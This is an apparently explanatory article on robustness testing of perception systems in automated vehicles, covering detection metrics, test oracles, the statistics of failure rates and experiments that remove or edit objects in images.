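# Robustness testing of perception systems: altered scenes, degraded data, fuzzing and fault injection

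## What perception systems do and what a robustness test changes

A perception system is the part of an automated vehicle or robot that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. It consists of the sensors, the trained models that recognise things in the data, and the ordinary software around them. Robustness testing means deliberately changing what the system receives and checking whether it still works. A tester might erase a parked car from a photograph, blur a camera frame, or put a corrupted number into a message between two programs. Much of the research concerns road vehicles, where a wrong description of the street can lead a car to hit someone.

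### One street scene, from sensors to planner

A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street. A van is stopped at the kerb, a pedestrian is stepping out from behind it, a cyclist is approaching in the other lane, and there is a stop sign at the junction ahead. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides a typical automated driving system into modules for sensing, perception, planning and control, and information about this street passes through them in that order.

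The camera supplies a grid of pixels, which record colour and brightness but don't measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. It produces a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional positions where the pulses hit something. The van returns many points and the half-hidden pedestrian only a few. Tang and colleagues note that shadows and bright sunlight disturb cameras more than lidar. Many vehicles also carry radar, which uses radio waves to find obstacles.

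Next, an object detector, usually a deep neural network, marks each object with a bounding box, a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The box is two-dimensional if the detector works on an image and three-dimensional if it works on a point cloud. The software then discards boxes whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold, so a pedestrian the network detected with a score of 0.4 can be missing from the output. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel or lidar point, which suits things that don't fit well in a box, such as the drivable surface of the road.

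Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors about the same object. The camera is good at distinguishing cyclists from pedestrians, and the lidar is good at measuring their distance. Some designs merge the raw data or the networks' intermediate results, and others merge finished detections. Tracking links detections over time. It gives a cyclist one identity across frames, estimates her speed from her changing position, and can keep estimating her position when the detector misses her in a frame. A single missed detection may therefore do no harm, since at ten frames a second the car covers about 1.4 metres per frame. If a pedestrian goes undetected for a full second, however, the car travels nearly 14 metres in that time.

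The perception system outputs a world model, typically a list of objects with their positions, speeds and classes. The planning module predicts where those objects will go and chooses a trajectory, and the control module turns the trajectory into steering and braking. End-to-end designs replace these modules with a single trained model that maps sensor data to driving commands. Such a model may not produce an object list to inspect, in which case the tester has to judge the driving instead.

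Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, sort the possible errors in a world model into three kinds: wrong estimates of an object's state (such as underestimating a cyclist's speed), missed or invented objects, and wrong classifications. How much harm an error causes depends on the rest of the vehicle. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give the example of an unfamiliar sign ordering drivers to stop. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on, but if it mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, the car still stops. Perception errors can also affect other modules. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing individual modules, therefore accounts for perception error when it scores the prediction module,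 which uses perception's output.

### What counts as robust

Software engineers usually define robustness as the degree to which a system or component works correctly when its inputs are invalid or its environment is stressful. The definition comes from a 1990 IEEE glossary, and *A Systematic Review of Software Robustness* (Shahrokni and Feldt, 2013) uses it as a starting point. Perception systems face both problems. Fog, low sun and a dirty lens are stressful conditions, in which the data are genuine but poor. A lidar point whose distance is recorded as "not a number" is an invalid input.

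A newer definition, from the ISO/IEC 22989 standard on AI terminology, is the ability of an AI system to "maintain its level of performance under any ...", as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports. A system can meet this definition without meeting the older one. For example, a detector that finds 60% of pedestrians both on a clear day and in fog has maintained its level of performance, but it misses too many to be called correct. A robustness result is therefore hard to interpret without the scores on both the altered data and the original data.

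The word "correctly" in the older definition is hard to apply to perception. Engineers can check a braking controller against a specification, but Hoss and colleagues point out that they cannot write a full specification for perception beyond defining the training set, so testing is generally incomplete. In practice, testers compare the output with ground truth, a trusted record of what was really there, often in the form of hand-drawn boxes.

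### Scoring a detector

The comparison usually starts with intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose the true box around the pedestrian measures 100 by 100 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels to one side. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000. The IoU is therefore 0.67, a third below a perfect score, although the box is displaced by only a fifth of its width. For a distant pedestrian whose box measures 40 by 40 pixels, the same 20-pixel displacement gives an IoU of 0.33.

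A threshold on this overlap determines whether a detection counts as correct. The PASCAL VOC benchmark for object detection uses 0.5, while the later COCO benchmark averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) explains. The displaced box counts as a true positive at 0.5, but at 0.7 it produces two errors, because the box becomes a false positive (a detection with no object to match) and the pedestrian becomes a false negative (an object the detector missed).

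Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. Both depend on the confidence threshold. For example, a detector might return five boxes for a recording with four pedestrians. Ranked from highest to lowest confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are hits, and the third and fifth are false alarms.

| Boxes kept | Hits | Precision | Recall |
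|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) summarizes the table in one number, roughly the area under the precision-recall curve. The 11-point version, which *SCP* (2023) uses for detection in lidar data, averages the best precision available at or above each of eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1). Here the best precision is 1.00 at six levels, 0.75 at two, and 0 at the last three, because the detector never found the fourth pedestrian. The average is 7.5 ÷ 11, or 0.68. COCO uses 101 recall levels.

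AP is useful for comparing detectors. It is much less informative about a particular vehicle, which runs at a single confidence threshold. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that such averages carry limited information about absolute performance in one configuration. AP also gives no extra weight to the pedestrian directly in front of the car. Plain error counts matter more for safety arguments. Hoss and colleagues note that UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, requires at least the false negative and false positive rates as evidence that perception performs acceptably.

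### Why driving more miles is not enough

An alternative to altering data is to drive many miles and count the crashes. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, calculated how many miles this would take. They used New York's medallion taxi fleet as the human benchmark. Its 13,437 cars covered about 941 million miles a year and had seven critical crashes (those with a death or serious injury) in 2015, or one per 134 million miles.

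If critical crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, a fleet with the taxis' crash rate has a probability of e^(−t/134) of driving t million miles without one. To claim with 95% confidence that a new vehicle is at least as safe, testers must drive it without a critical crash until this probability drops to 5%, which takes 134 × ln 20, or about 401 million miles. The requirement is 308.5 million miles for 90% confidence and 617.1 million for 99%. A single crash during the test would raise the 95% requirement to about 636 million. Koopman and Wagner call their test lengths optimistic because the calculation also assumes that the test miles are representative of later service. A similar calculation in *Driving to safety* gave hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years to drive.

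Fleets have grown since. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles against 0.21 for its human benchmark. Waymo has said its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, a rate at which 401 million miles would take less than two years. The required mileage also depends on the benchmark. A rate of 0.21 per million miles is one crash in 4.8 million miles, about 28 times the taxi figure, so the same formula gives a requirement of only about 14 million crash-free miles.

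Mileage can now support claims about serious injuries that looked out of reach in 2016, but Waymo describes the data as retrospective validation and bases its judgement of readiness on other methods. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. A software change can require new evidence, and road testing exposes other road users to the failures that testers want to find, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. The fleet total is of little use to a developer who wants to know today whether the system still detects pedestrians through a dirty lens after last night's software update. Koopman and Wagner proposed fault injection, the deliberate introduction of errors, as a more efficient way to test such edge cases.

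### The four parts of a test

A robustness test begins with a seed input, which is the original image, point cloud or recording, such as the camera frame with the van and the pedestrian. The tester applies a mutation, which is any deliberate change to the seed input or to data inside the system, such as erasing the van. The system under test, which may be the detector alone, the whole perception system or the complete vehicle, then processes the result. The oracle is the rule for deciding whether the response is a failure. Here the rule could be that the detector must still find the pedestrian. This is a simple metamorphic relation, a statement of how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way.

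Hoss and colleagues divide a perception test slightly differently, into scenario, reference, metric and criteria. The seed input and the mutation make up the scenario. The oracle covers the other three, with a true box as the reference, IoU as the metric and "at least 0.5" as the criterion. On the road, the reference is hard to obtain because a second, better perception system has to observe the same scene. Mutation makes this easier because the tester knows exactly what changed and can often reuse the original labels.

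What counts as a failure depends on which system is under test. If the mutation makes the detector lose the pedestrian for one frame, a test of the detector fails, but a test of the whole perception system may pass because the tracker kept following the pedestrian through that frame. Tests also differ in whether the vehicle's reactions affect later input. In an offline test on a recording, the system's output has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, normally in a simulator, braking for the pedestrian changes every later frame.

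### Where a mutation can enter

A tester can introduce mutations at four places: the scene, the sensor data, a message inside the software, or the finished perception output. An early mutation exercises everything downstream, but the tester then has to work out which component failed. Introducing the mutation late isolates the planner but doesn't show whether perception would ever make the injected error.

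Some mutations change the scene itself, either in a simulator or by editing a recording to look as if the street had been different. Removing or altering an object tests whether the system's detection of other objects depends on it when it shouldn't. For example, the system may stop detecting a pedestrian after an edit removes a nearby van. Adding an object tests whether the system detects it and still detects the objects it detected before.

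Corruptions lower the quality of sensor data without targeting any particular model. Testers add noise, blur images or remove lidar points, and measure how fast performance falls as they raise the severity, which sets how strong the corruption is. They also simulate fog, rain, snow and glare to measure the same effect under conditions the vehicle will meet in service. Random corruption can easily miss the worst case, so other methods search for the degradation that does the most damage within a limit on its strength.

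Fuzzing is automated testing with large numbers of generated or mutated inputs. It can start from any of these points and is used to find failures that no tester thought to look for.

Fault injection reaches further into the system. Some injected faults could occur in real use, such as a frozen camera image or a pedestrian deleted from the object list, and these test whether the vehicle stays safe when a component fails. Testers also inject values that normal operation should never produce, such as an infinite speed for a cyclist, to see whether the software rejects them or crashes. Operating systems were tested this way long before cars were. Koopman and Wagner list several places to inject such values: the arguments of a subroutine call, a number passed between components, a message on the network that links the vehicle's control units, or an entire lidar data set.

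## Deciding whether an altered input has exposed a failure

Suppose a tester erases the van from the street scene, and the detector then returns two boxes instead of three. Someone has to decide whether two is correct. Hand-drawn boxes may provide the answer for the original recording, but nobody has labelled the edited image. Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European standards body ETSI, lists it among the reasons why AI is harder to test than traditional software. The report is mainly about attacks, but it notes that poor robustness can cause both safety and security problems, and the oracles it describes work for both.

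### Metamorphic relations and their tolerances

If f is the detector, x the seed input and m the mutation, then f(x) is the list of boxes for the original image and f(m(x)) is the list for the altered one. A metamorphic relation is a condition relating the two lists, which the tester can check without knowing the correct list for either image.

| Mutation | Relation | What the tolerance must allow |
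|---|---|---|
| Remove object r | f(m(x)) ≈ f(x) without the box for r | Small shifts of the other boxes; new boxes for objects that r had hidden |
| Insert object a | f(m(x)) ≈ f(x) plus a box for a | Small shifts; loss of boxes for objects that a now hides |
| Add mild noise | f(m(x)) ≈ f(x) | Small shifts; small changes in confidence |

The sign ≈ can mean that every box in one list has a partner of the same class in the other, with an IoU of at least 0.5. Exact equality would be too strict, because boxes move by a few pixels for harmless reasons. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, wrote the insertion and removal relations in this form for lidar detectors that combine data from several vehicles. They warned that strict equality can produce many false alarms, and replaced it with a softer criterion based on average precision.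 *TigAug* (2025), a method for testing traffic light detection, uses a similar criterion. But average precision over a large test set barely changes when one pedestrian disappears from the detections, so it can hide a real loss that matching box by box would reveal.

Removing or inserting an object changes what else is visible. If erasing a van reveals a pedestrian behind it, the detector's extra box is correct. Guo and colleagues therefore reconstruct the ground and the objects behind whatever they delete, so that they know what should appear there. When they insert a vehicle, they accept only positions where it is less than 90% blocked from the view of at least one cooperating vehicle.

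Mild noise shifts the confidence scores without changing the scene. With a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 disappears from the output, although the network's response has hardly changed. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) handles this by sorting changes in confidence and box position into four levels (minor, small, moderate and large) and counting only moderate and large changes as violations. It leaves the thresholds to domain experts and suggests stricter ones where safety matters.

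Under strong noise, even a good detector will miss some objects, so the tester needs a weaker relation. The tester can require f(m(x)) to be a subset of f(x), which allows the detector to miss objects but not to report new ones. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) includes this subset rule among its general patterns for deriving relations. ETSI regards finding good relations as the main challenge of metamorphic testing.

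### Four oracles compared

A metamorphic relation is one of four common oracles. Another is to inherit the labels: the tester keeps the hand-drawn boxes of the seed input, adjusts them for the known change, and scores the altered output against them. The two can disagree about the same results. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 labelled pedestrians and the tester adds mild noise to every image:

| | Found after the mutation | Missed after the mutation |
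|---|---|---|
| **Found before** | 880 | 70 |
| **Missed before** | 20 | 30 |

Inherited labels give 100 failures, the whole right-hand column. The detector lost only 70 of these pedestrians when the noise was added, and had already missed the other 30 in the original image. The metamorphic relation gives 90 violations, which are the 70 losses plus 20 pedestrians the detector found only in the noisy image. In those 20 cases, the output for the noisy image is the correct one. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) states the general rule that a violation means the system was wrong on the original image, the modified image or both.

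The relation never flags the 30 pedestrians missed both times, because the two outputs agree. This is its most serious weakness for safety, since a detector that never detects people in wheelchairs would pass every relation about them. Checking against inherited labels catches such errors, but it requires labelled seeds, and most recordings from a vehicle fleet are unlabelled. Where labels exist, it's best to report all four cells of the table.

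A tester can look for failures without labels by running a second, independent detector on the same altered image and treating any difference as a suspected failure. This is called differential testing. DeepXplore, an early tool for testing neural networks, originally searched for inputs on which several networks disagreed. The second detector could expose the 30 pedestrians if it finds them. But ETSI points out that the reference system, here the second detector, also makes errors, which can cause false alarms and missed failures. Two detectors trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes, and when they disagree, someone still has to find out which one is wrong.

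A safety invariant is a condition on the behaviour of the whole system, for example that the car must always stay at least a metre from any pedestrian. It needs no bounding boxes for the altered image and filters out perception errors that have no effect on the driving, but this filtering makes it a weak test of perception. If the detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the run still passes. Checking distances also requires a simulator that tracks everyone's position. Some simpler conditions apply to the software alone. For example, ETSI describes using "not a number" as an oracle, because its appearance in a network's calculations reveals a numerical error whatever the image showed.

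### When the altered image is a bad test

All four oracles can give a wrong verdict if the mutation goes wrong. The mutation may hide the object, as when simulated fog becomes so thick that nobody could see the pedestrian. It may change the correct answer, as when a traffic light is recoloured from red to green. A tester who keeps the old label will then record a failure when the detector was right. The mutation may also leave artefacts, such as a smeared patch where the van used to be, and the detector may react to the smear rather than to the van's absence.

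Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens. They call an input valid if a human can confidently give it a label from the system's domain. A valid input need not be realistic, since a digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as a dog. They ran five test generators against image classifiers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects (ImageNet). Each generator produced 100 images for each digit dataset, starting from a "5", and four of the five also produced 20 for ImageNet, starting from "pizza". The classifiers had mislabelled every image, so each counted as a failure that the generator had found.

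They then recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing platform to say what the images showed. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded any image whose judges disagreed about its validity. The table gives the percentage of images that people judged valid and, among those, the percentage that still showed the original digit.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept |
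|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 |
| Sinvad | Internal code of a generative model | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 |
| Feature Perturbations | Internal features of a generative model | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than unrecognisable images. On house numbers, people judged 90% of Sinvad's images valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. In most of the others, the digit itself had changed, so the supposed misclassification was not an error. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images kept their label. The ImageNet results were better, with at least 83% of labels kept, but they rest on few images. For example, Sinvad's 60% validity score there represents six of the ten images on which the assessors agreed.

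The selection effect behind these figures also applies to street scenes, but the figures themselves don't carry over directly, because blurring a street image is unlikely to turn a pedestrian into a cyclist. A generator that keeps only the images on which the prediction differs from the old label will also keep the images whose correct label has changed. The problem should get worse as models improve, because genuine failures become rarer. This fits earlier work of their own that Riccio and Tonella cite, in which failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the generator targeted a high-quality model.

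Riccio and Tonella tried two automated validators to check whether inputs were valid. Both use a network that learns to reconstruct the training images, and they treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of an invalid input. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time. They rejected many handwritten digits that people could read easily, because the background was no longer pure black. On ImageNet they accepted every image, including those that people found meaningless. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed.

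Later work has not removed the need for human judgement. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) covers studies that measure the numerical distance between original and generated inputs, and others that rely on manual inspection. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried a statistical score of how far altered images have drifted from the originals. On one dataset, images that scored below about 0.06 generally looked valid. But they also found that some images were identifiable while others with the same score weren't.

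Human checks vary in what they can establish. Guo and colleagues asked 22 people, 14 of them with more than a year's experience in autonomous driving or vehicle communication, to rank scenes from two generation methods by realism. This ranking shows which method's scenes look more realistic, but both methods could still produce invalid tests. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses a more informative protocol. Raters judge whether each image still shows the original class, score its realism from 0 to 1, and can answer "unsure", which gives a separate measure of ambiguity. Even a small check of this kind is worth doing on the failures, because invalid tests are concentrated there.

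### How precise is a failure rate?

Suppose the tests are valid and the detector fails 20 of 400, or 5%. Another 400 tests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. For n independent tests and a measured failure rate p, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here the square root is √(0.05 × 0.95/400), or 0.0109, so the interval is 5% plus or minus 2.1 percentage points, from 2.9% to 7.1%. Halving its width would take four times as many tests. If the next software version fails 7% of another 400 tests, the 2-point increase could easily be chance, because the margin on the difference is about 3.3 points.

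The formula relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when failures are rare. Arif and colleagues give a minimum sample size of nine times the larger of p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p, which is 171 tests for a 5% failure rate and 891 for a 1% rate. If the detector passes all 400 tests, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which is wrong. The reasoning used earlier for crash-free miles applies instead, and puts the failure rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence.

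Outcomes from mutations of the same seed are often correlated, so each extra mutation usually adds less information than a test on a new seed. If the pedestrian in a seed image is small and dark, the detector will probably miss her in all ten blurred versions, and the tenth miss adds little information beyond the first. Survey statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of mutations per seed and ρ is the correlation between outcomes from the same seed. Suppose the 400 tests are ten mutations each of 40 seeds, and ρ is 0.3. The divisor is 3.7, so the tests carry about as much information as 108 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.1 to about 4.1 points. If ρ were 1, all ten versions would always pass or fail together, and the 400 tests would carry only as much information as 40 independent ones.

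Consecutive video frames have the same problem because frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same street. Using more seeds with fewer mutations of each helps. The tester can also calculate the interval by bootstrapping over seeds, which means repeatedly drawing 40 seeds at random with replacement, keeping all the mutations of each, and recording how much the failure rate varies across draws.

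Even when each failure is identified correctly, tests selected because they fail can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in general. Guo and colleagues, for instance, keep the generated scenes that score highest on a measure of likely errors, which is a sensible way to find defects but not to estimate a failure rate.

### What the draft ISO standard asks for

An international standard on these statistics, ISO/IEC 24029-3, is in preparation as the third part of a series on the robustness of neural networks. Its draft text is ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (December 2025). Voting on the draft has closed, on 28 April 2026 according to ISS, the Serbian standards body. ISO still lists the document as under development, so its requirements could change.

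The draft requires developers to describe the system's intended domain of use, specify the perturbations it should withstand, and set and justify pass thresholds before the assessment. They can then measure robustness in several ways, including the drop in performance between normal and altered conditions and the percentage of individual tests that fail. The failure percentage suits metamorphic relations because, as the draft notes, they work without labelled data. Where the data come in pairs, the normal and abnormal versions should differ only in the property under test, which rules out an edited image with a visible smear.

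Developers must assess each perturbation separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly, and three perturbations with six severity levels each, including zero, already give 216. Arif and colleagues ran only the tests with one or two perturbations and trained a statistical model to predict the rest. On five image and text classification tasks, the predicted average robustness was off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the network under test.

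The draft also requires repeat checks in service, against the same thresholds and at a frequency that depends on the risk. But it sets no numerical threshold, minimum number of tests or confidence level for a failure rate, and it treats the inputs in stability tests as independent. A developer with a 5% threshold and 18 failures in 400 tests could therefore declare the system robust because the observed failure rate is 4.5%, although the 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 6.5% even if every test comes from a different seed. A stricter developer would require the upper end of the interval to fall below the threshold.

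## Removing and altering objects in a scene

A detector can recognise a pedestrian from the pixels that show her, and also from context, which is the things that usually appear near pedestrians, such as kerbs and parked vehicles. Context helps when the pedestrian is small or half hidden, but a system that depends on it too heavily may fail on a street where the usual surroundings are missing. To measure this dependence, a tester can remove one object from an image and check whether the system still recognises the others.

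### How a tester removes an object

The tester chooses an object, such as a van at the kerb, and makes a mask that marks the pixels to erase. The mask can come from hand-drawn labels or a segmentation model. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2019) enlarged each mask slightly, which helps avoid leaving an outline of the object. An inpainting model, a neural network trained to fill holes in images, then replaces the masked area with plausible background. The tester runs the system on the original and edited images and compares the outputs everywhere except where the van was.

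The pedestrian's pixels are the same in both images. If her bounding box disappears from the second output, either the detector was relying on the van or the edit itself disturbed it. The test shows reliance on context if the tester can rule out a disturbance from the edit.

Inpainting works poorly on large objects because the inpainting model has to invent most of the image. Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, and never removed large background classes such as road and sky. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) applies the same 30% limit in a more automated procedure. A vision-language model (which takes images and text as input) lists the objects, the software segments them, an image generator fills the holes, and people review the images flagged for incomplete removal. Because of this limit, the method can't test what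 happens when a lorry that fills the view is removed.

Objects also affect pixels outside their outlines, for example through shadows and reflections. *OSOR* (2026), a removal model, treats erasing these effects as part of the task. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses object removal to test models that produce both written reasoning and driving actions. It excludes a case if, for instance, the red glare of a car's tail lights remains after the car is removed. Driving models take several frames as input, so the object has to be removed from each one. For one of the three models tested, this required 1,332 masks for 157 objects, or about 8.5 per object.

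The inpainting model can also fill the hole with a new object. *OmniPaint* (2025) proposes a score for removal quality that penalises both object-like shapes in the filled region and a poor match with the surroundings.

### Cars, roads and sidewalks

Shetty and colleagues tested a segmentation model called UPerNet on ADE20k, a dataset with 140 labelled classes. They removed objects from 90 of these classes, one at a time, and measured the effect on all 140. For an affected class i and a removed class j, they calculated

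AR(i, j) = (images where removing j changes the IoU of i by at least α) ÷ (images containing both i and j).

IoU here compares the predicted and true regions of a class rather than boxes, and α is a chosen threshold. Removing cars affected the segmentation of roads in 21% of cases and of sidewalks in 22%. In one example, after a car was removed, the model marked a sidewalk that didn't exist. Shetty and colleagues concluded that the model often used cars to distinguish roads from sidewalks, which they considered potentially catastrophic for self-driving cars.

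Shetty and colleagues also tested four other segmentation networks and found that removing cars affected sidewalk segmentation in 18–22% of cases. The most accurate of the four was affected most often. All of these models date from 2018 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

The measure counts both improvements and deteriorations in segmentation. Most changes were for the worse, but removing a lamp improved the segmentation of ceiling lights. Some dependence on context is reasonable. Removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in half of the cases, often because the model relabelled the pot as a trash can, which an empty pot does resemble. The model's dependence on cars to segment the road is harder to defend when the road surface is in plain view.

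Unedited photographs showed a similar pattern:

| Real images | Number | Road IoU | Sidewalk IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cars | 258 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Without cars | 149 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Inpainting can't have caused this gap, since nobody edited these images. But places without cars may differ from ordinary streets in other ways, such as unusual paving. The edited images avoid that problem because the street stays the same, so the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

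### Missing what is there and reporting what is not

A system that relies on context may miss an object that appears without the things usually found with it, or report an absent object because those things are present. Shetty and colleagues studied both failures with a classifier that scores an image for each of the 80 object classes in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.

One edit to a photograph of a keyboard and monitors removed the keyboard, and another removed the monitors. The classifier gave a keyboard score of 4.67 to the image without the keyboard and 1.99 to the image with the keyboard, which should have scored higher.

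Across the dataset, 34% of cases contained at least one such reversal. Images with many objects have more chances to fail this strict test, because each object yields another edited image. When Shetty and colleagues used the average score over these edits instead, the figure fell to 24%. The classifier for computer mice failed the strict test in 95% of cases, despite an average precision of 0.88 on ordinary photographs. Its average precision was high because most of the test photographs had the usual context too. Image size may have contributed to the failures, since a mouse can be only a few pixels wide at the classifier's resolution of 256 × 256 pixels.

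The threshold for reporting an object determines which of the two failures a reversed pair of scores would cause in use. With a threshold of 3, the classifier would miss the real keyboard and report the absent one. With a threshold of 1, it would only make the false report, and with a threshold of 5 it would only miss the real keyboard. A tester should therefore count failures at the threshold the vehicle uses, and count the two kinds separately, because missing a pedestrian has very different consequences from braking for a stop sign that isn't there.

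Recent vision-language models still make false reports of this kind. *HII-DPO* (2026) removed prominent objects from images and asked models to describe what remained. Models of various sizes and designs mentioned the removed objects. The paper attributes this to the objects being common in that type of scene, such as a stop sign at a crossroads. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten models on 118 edited images and found that they often reported seeing an essential part that had been removed. The images were hand-picked, so the results can't show how common the error is in ordinary scenes.

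Object detectors may behave differently, since they have to put a box around what they report. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested Grounding DINO, which detects objects described in a text prompt, on 21 street images in which inpainting had erased an object from the road. The detector reported nothing in the erased object's place in any of them. With so few images, the result only shows with 95% confidence that the rate of false reports is below about 13%. The erased objects were also items such as toys that someone had placed on the road, and an empty road contains few cues that could lead a detector to report a toy.

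### Is the system reacting to the edit?

The main objection to object removal is that the system may react to artefacts in the filled patch rather than to the missing object. Testers can check for this by inpainting a region of the same size that contains no object and seeing whether the output changes.

Shetty and colleagues flipped the mask horizontally, so that the inpainting model filled a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the car in place. The segmentation was virtually identical to the original, whereas removing the car changed it a great deal. However, they show this for only two images, one with a car and one with a sign, and don't report a rate for the whole dataset.

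They also argue that removing an object affected only a few classes, whereas editing traces should have affected all of them. This evidence is reasonable but inconclusive. Cars often stand near the boundary between road and sidewalk, where a poor fill could do more damage than on a blank wall, while a flipped mask may land on a building or the sky. A more convincing control would fill a patch of empty road beside the kerb that matches the removed car in size and position relative to the boundary.

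The tester can then subtract the control's rate of changed outputs from the rate for object removal. Suppose removing cars changes the road segmentation in 22 of 100 images, and the control, filling an empty region, changes it in 6 of the same 100. The estimate of context dependence is 16 percentage points. If the control changed the segmentation in 20 images, the test would provide almost no evidence of context dependence.

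The control image is more important when a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, edits the scene. Many diffusion models compress the image into a smaller numerical code, edit the code and then decode it, which can change pixels far from the mask. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) passed real images through the compression stage of Stable Diffusion 1.4, without any inpainting, and found larger errors in images with more fine detail (a correlation of 0.94). These errors matter for distant pedestrians, who may consist almost entirely of fine detail. The control image therefore has to go through the same software as the test image. Pasting the original pixels back outside the mask removes the distant changes but can leave a visible join. *Order within Chaos* (2026) explains that combining the original and edited images in compressed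 form can also produce seams near the edge of the mask.

Mütze and colleagues looked at a related question, which is whether a detector mistakes the traces themselves for an object. Their check of the 21 erased objects was one of four small tests, all with the prompt "object on the street":

| What they put on the road | Images | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| White oval | 179 | 175 |
| Grey oval | 179 | 162 |
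| Patch copied from elsewhere on the road | 16 | 1 |
| Inpainted background with no object | 21 | 0 |

The ovals provide little evidence about editing traces, because a large white oval on the road is arguably an object. The copied patches are more informative because they had sharp edges but contained only road. The detector reported just one of them. These tests suggest that traces rarely cause false detections at the edited spot. They don't show whether a patch disturbs the detection of objects elsewhere in the image, which is the concern in a removal test.

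### Changing an object's colour, material, size or position

A tester can also alter an object instead of removing it. In copy-and-paste editing, the tester cuts the object out, moves or resizes it, pastes it back and fills the remaining hole. The object's appearance stays the same, and the tester can move or resize its label in the same way. But shadows and perspective may no longer fit. For example, a van moved further down the road without being shrunk will look too large.

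Diffusion-based editing redraws the object from a text instruction. Unlike cutting and pasting, it can turn a painted surface into a wooden one, but it may also change the object's shape, so that the old label no longer fits. It can alter the surroundings too, which *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls "edits leakage".

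Yin and colleagues used both approaches to build edited versions of Pascal VOC and COCO-Stuff. To change an object's colour or material, they use one model to describe the photograph, another to change a single attribute in the description, and a diffusion model to redraw the object. The software uses the original segmentation label to preserve the object's outline and repeatedly restores the area outside the mask. To change size or position, the software cuts out the object, shrinks or moves it, and uses a diffusion model only to fill the uncovered background.

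They tested 13 segmentation models and measured mean IoU (mIoU), the average IoU over all classes, in percent. As a control for the colour and material edits, they also redrew the images from the unchanged description, which lowered the average score by only 1.2 points on Pascal VOC and 0.7 on COCO-Stuff. In the table, "before" refers to these redrawn images for colour and material edits, and to the original photographs for size and position edits.

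| Edit | Method | Pascal VOC: before | After | COCO-Stuff: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Diffusion | 83.2 | 80.5 | 43.9 | 41.9 |
| Material | Diffusion | 83.2 | 60.0 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
| Smaller size | Copy-and-paste | 72.8 | 69.7 | 23.6 | 20.1 |
| New position | Copy-and-paste | 72.8 | 69.5 | 23.6 | 21.6 |

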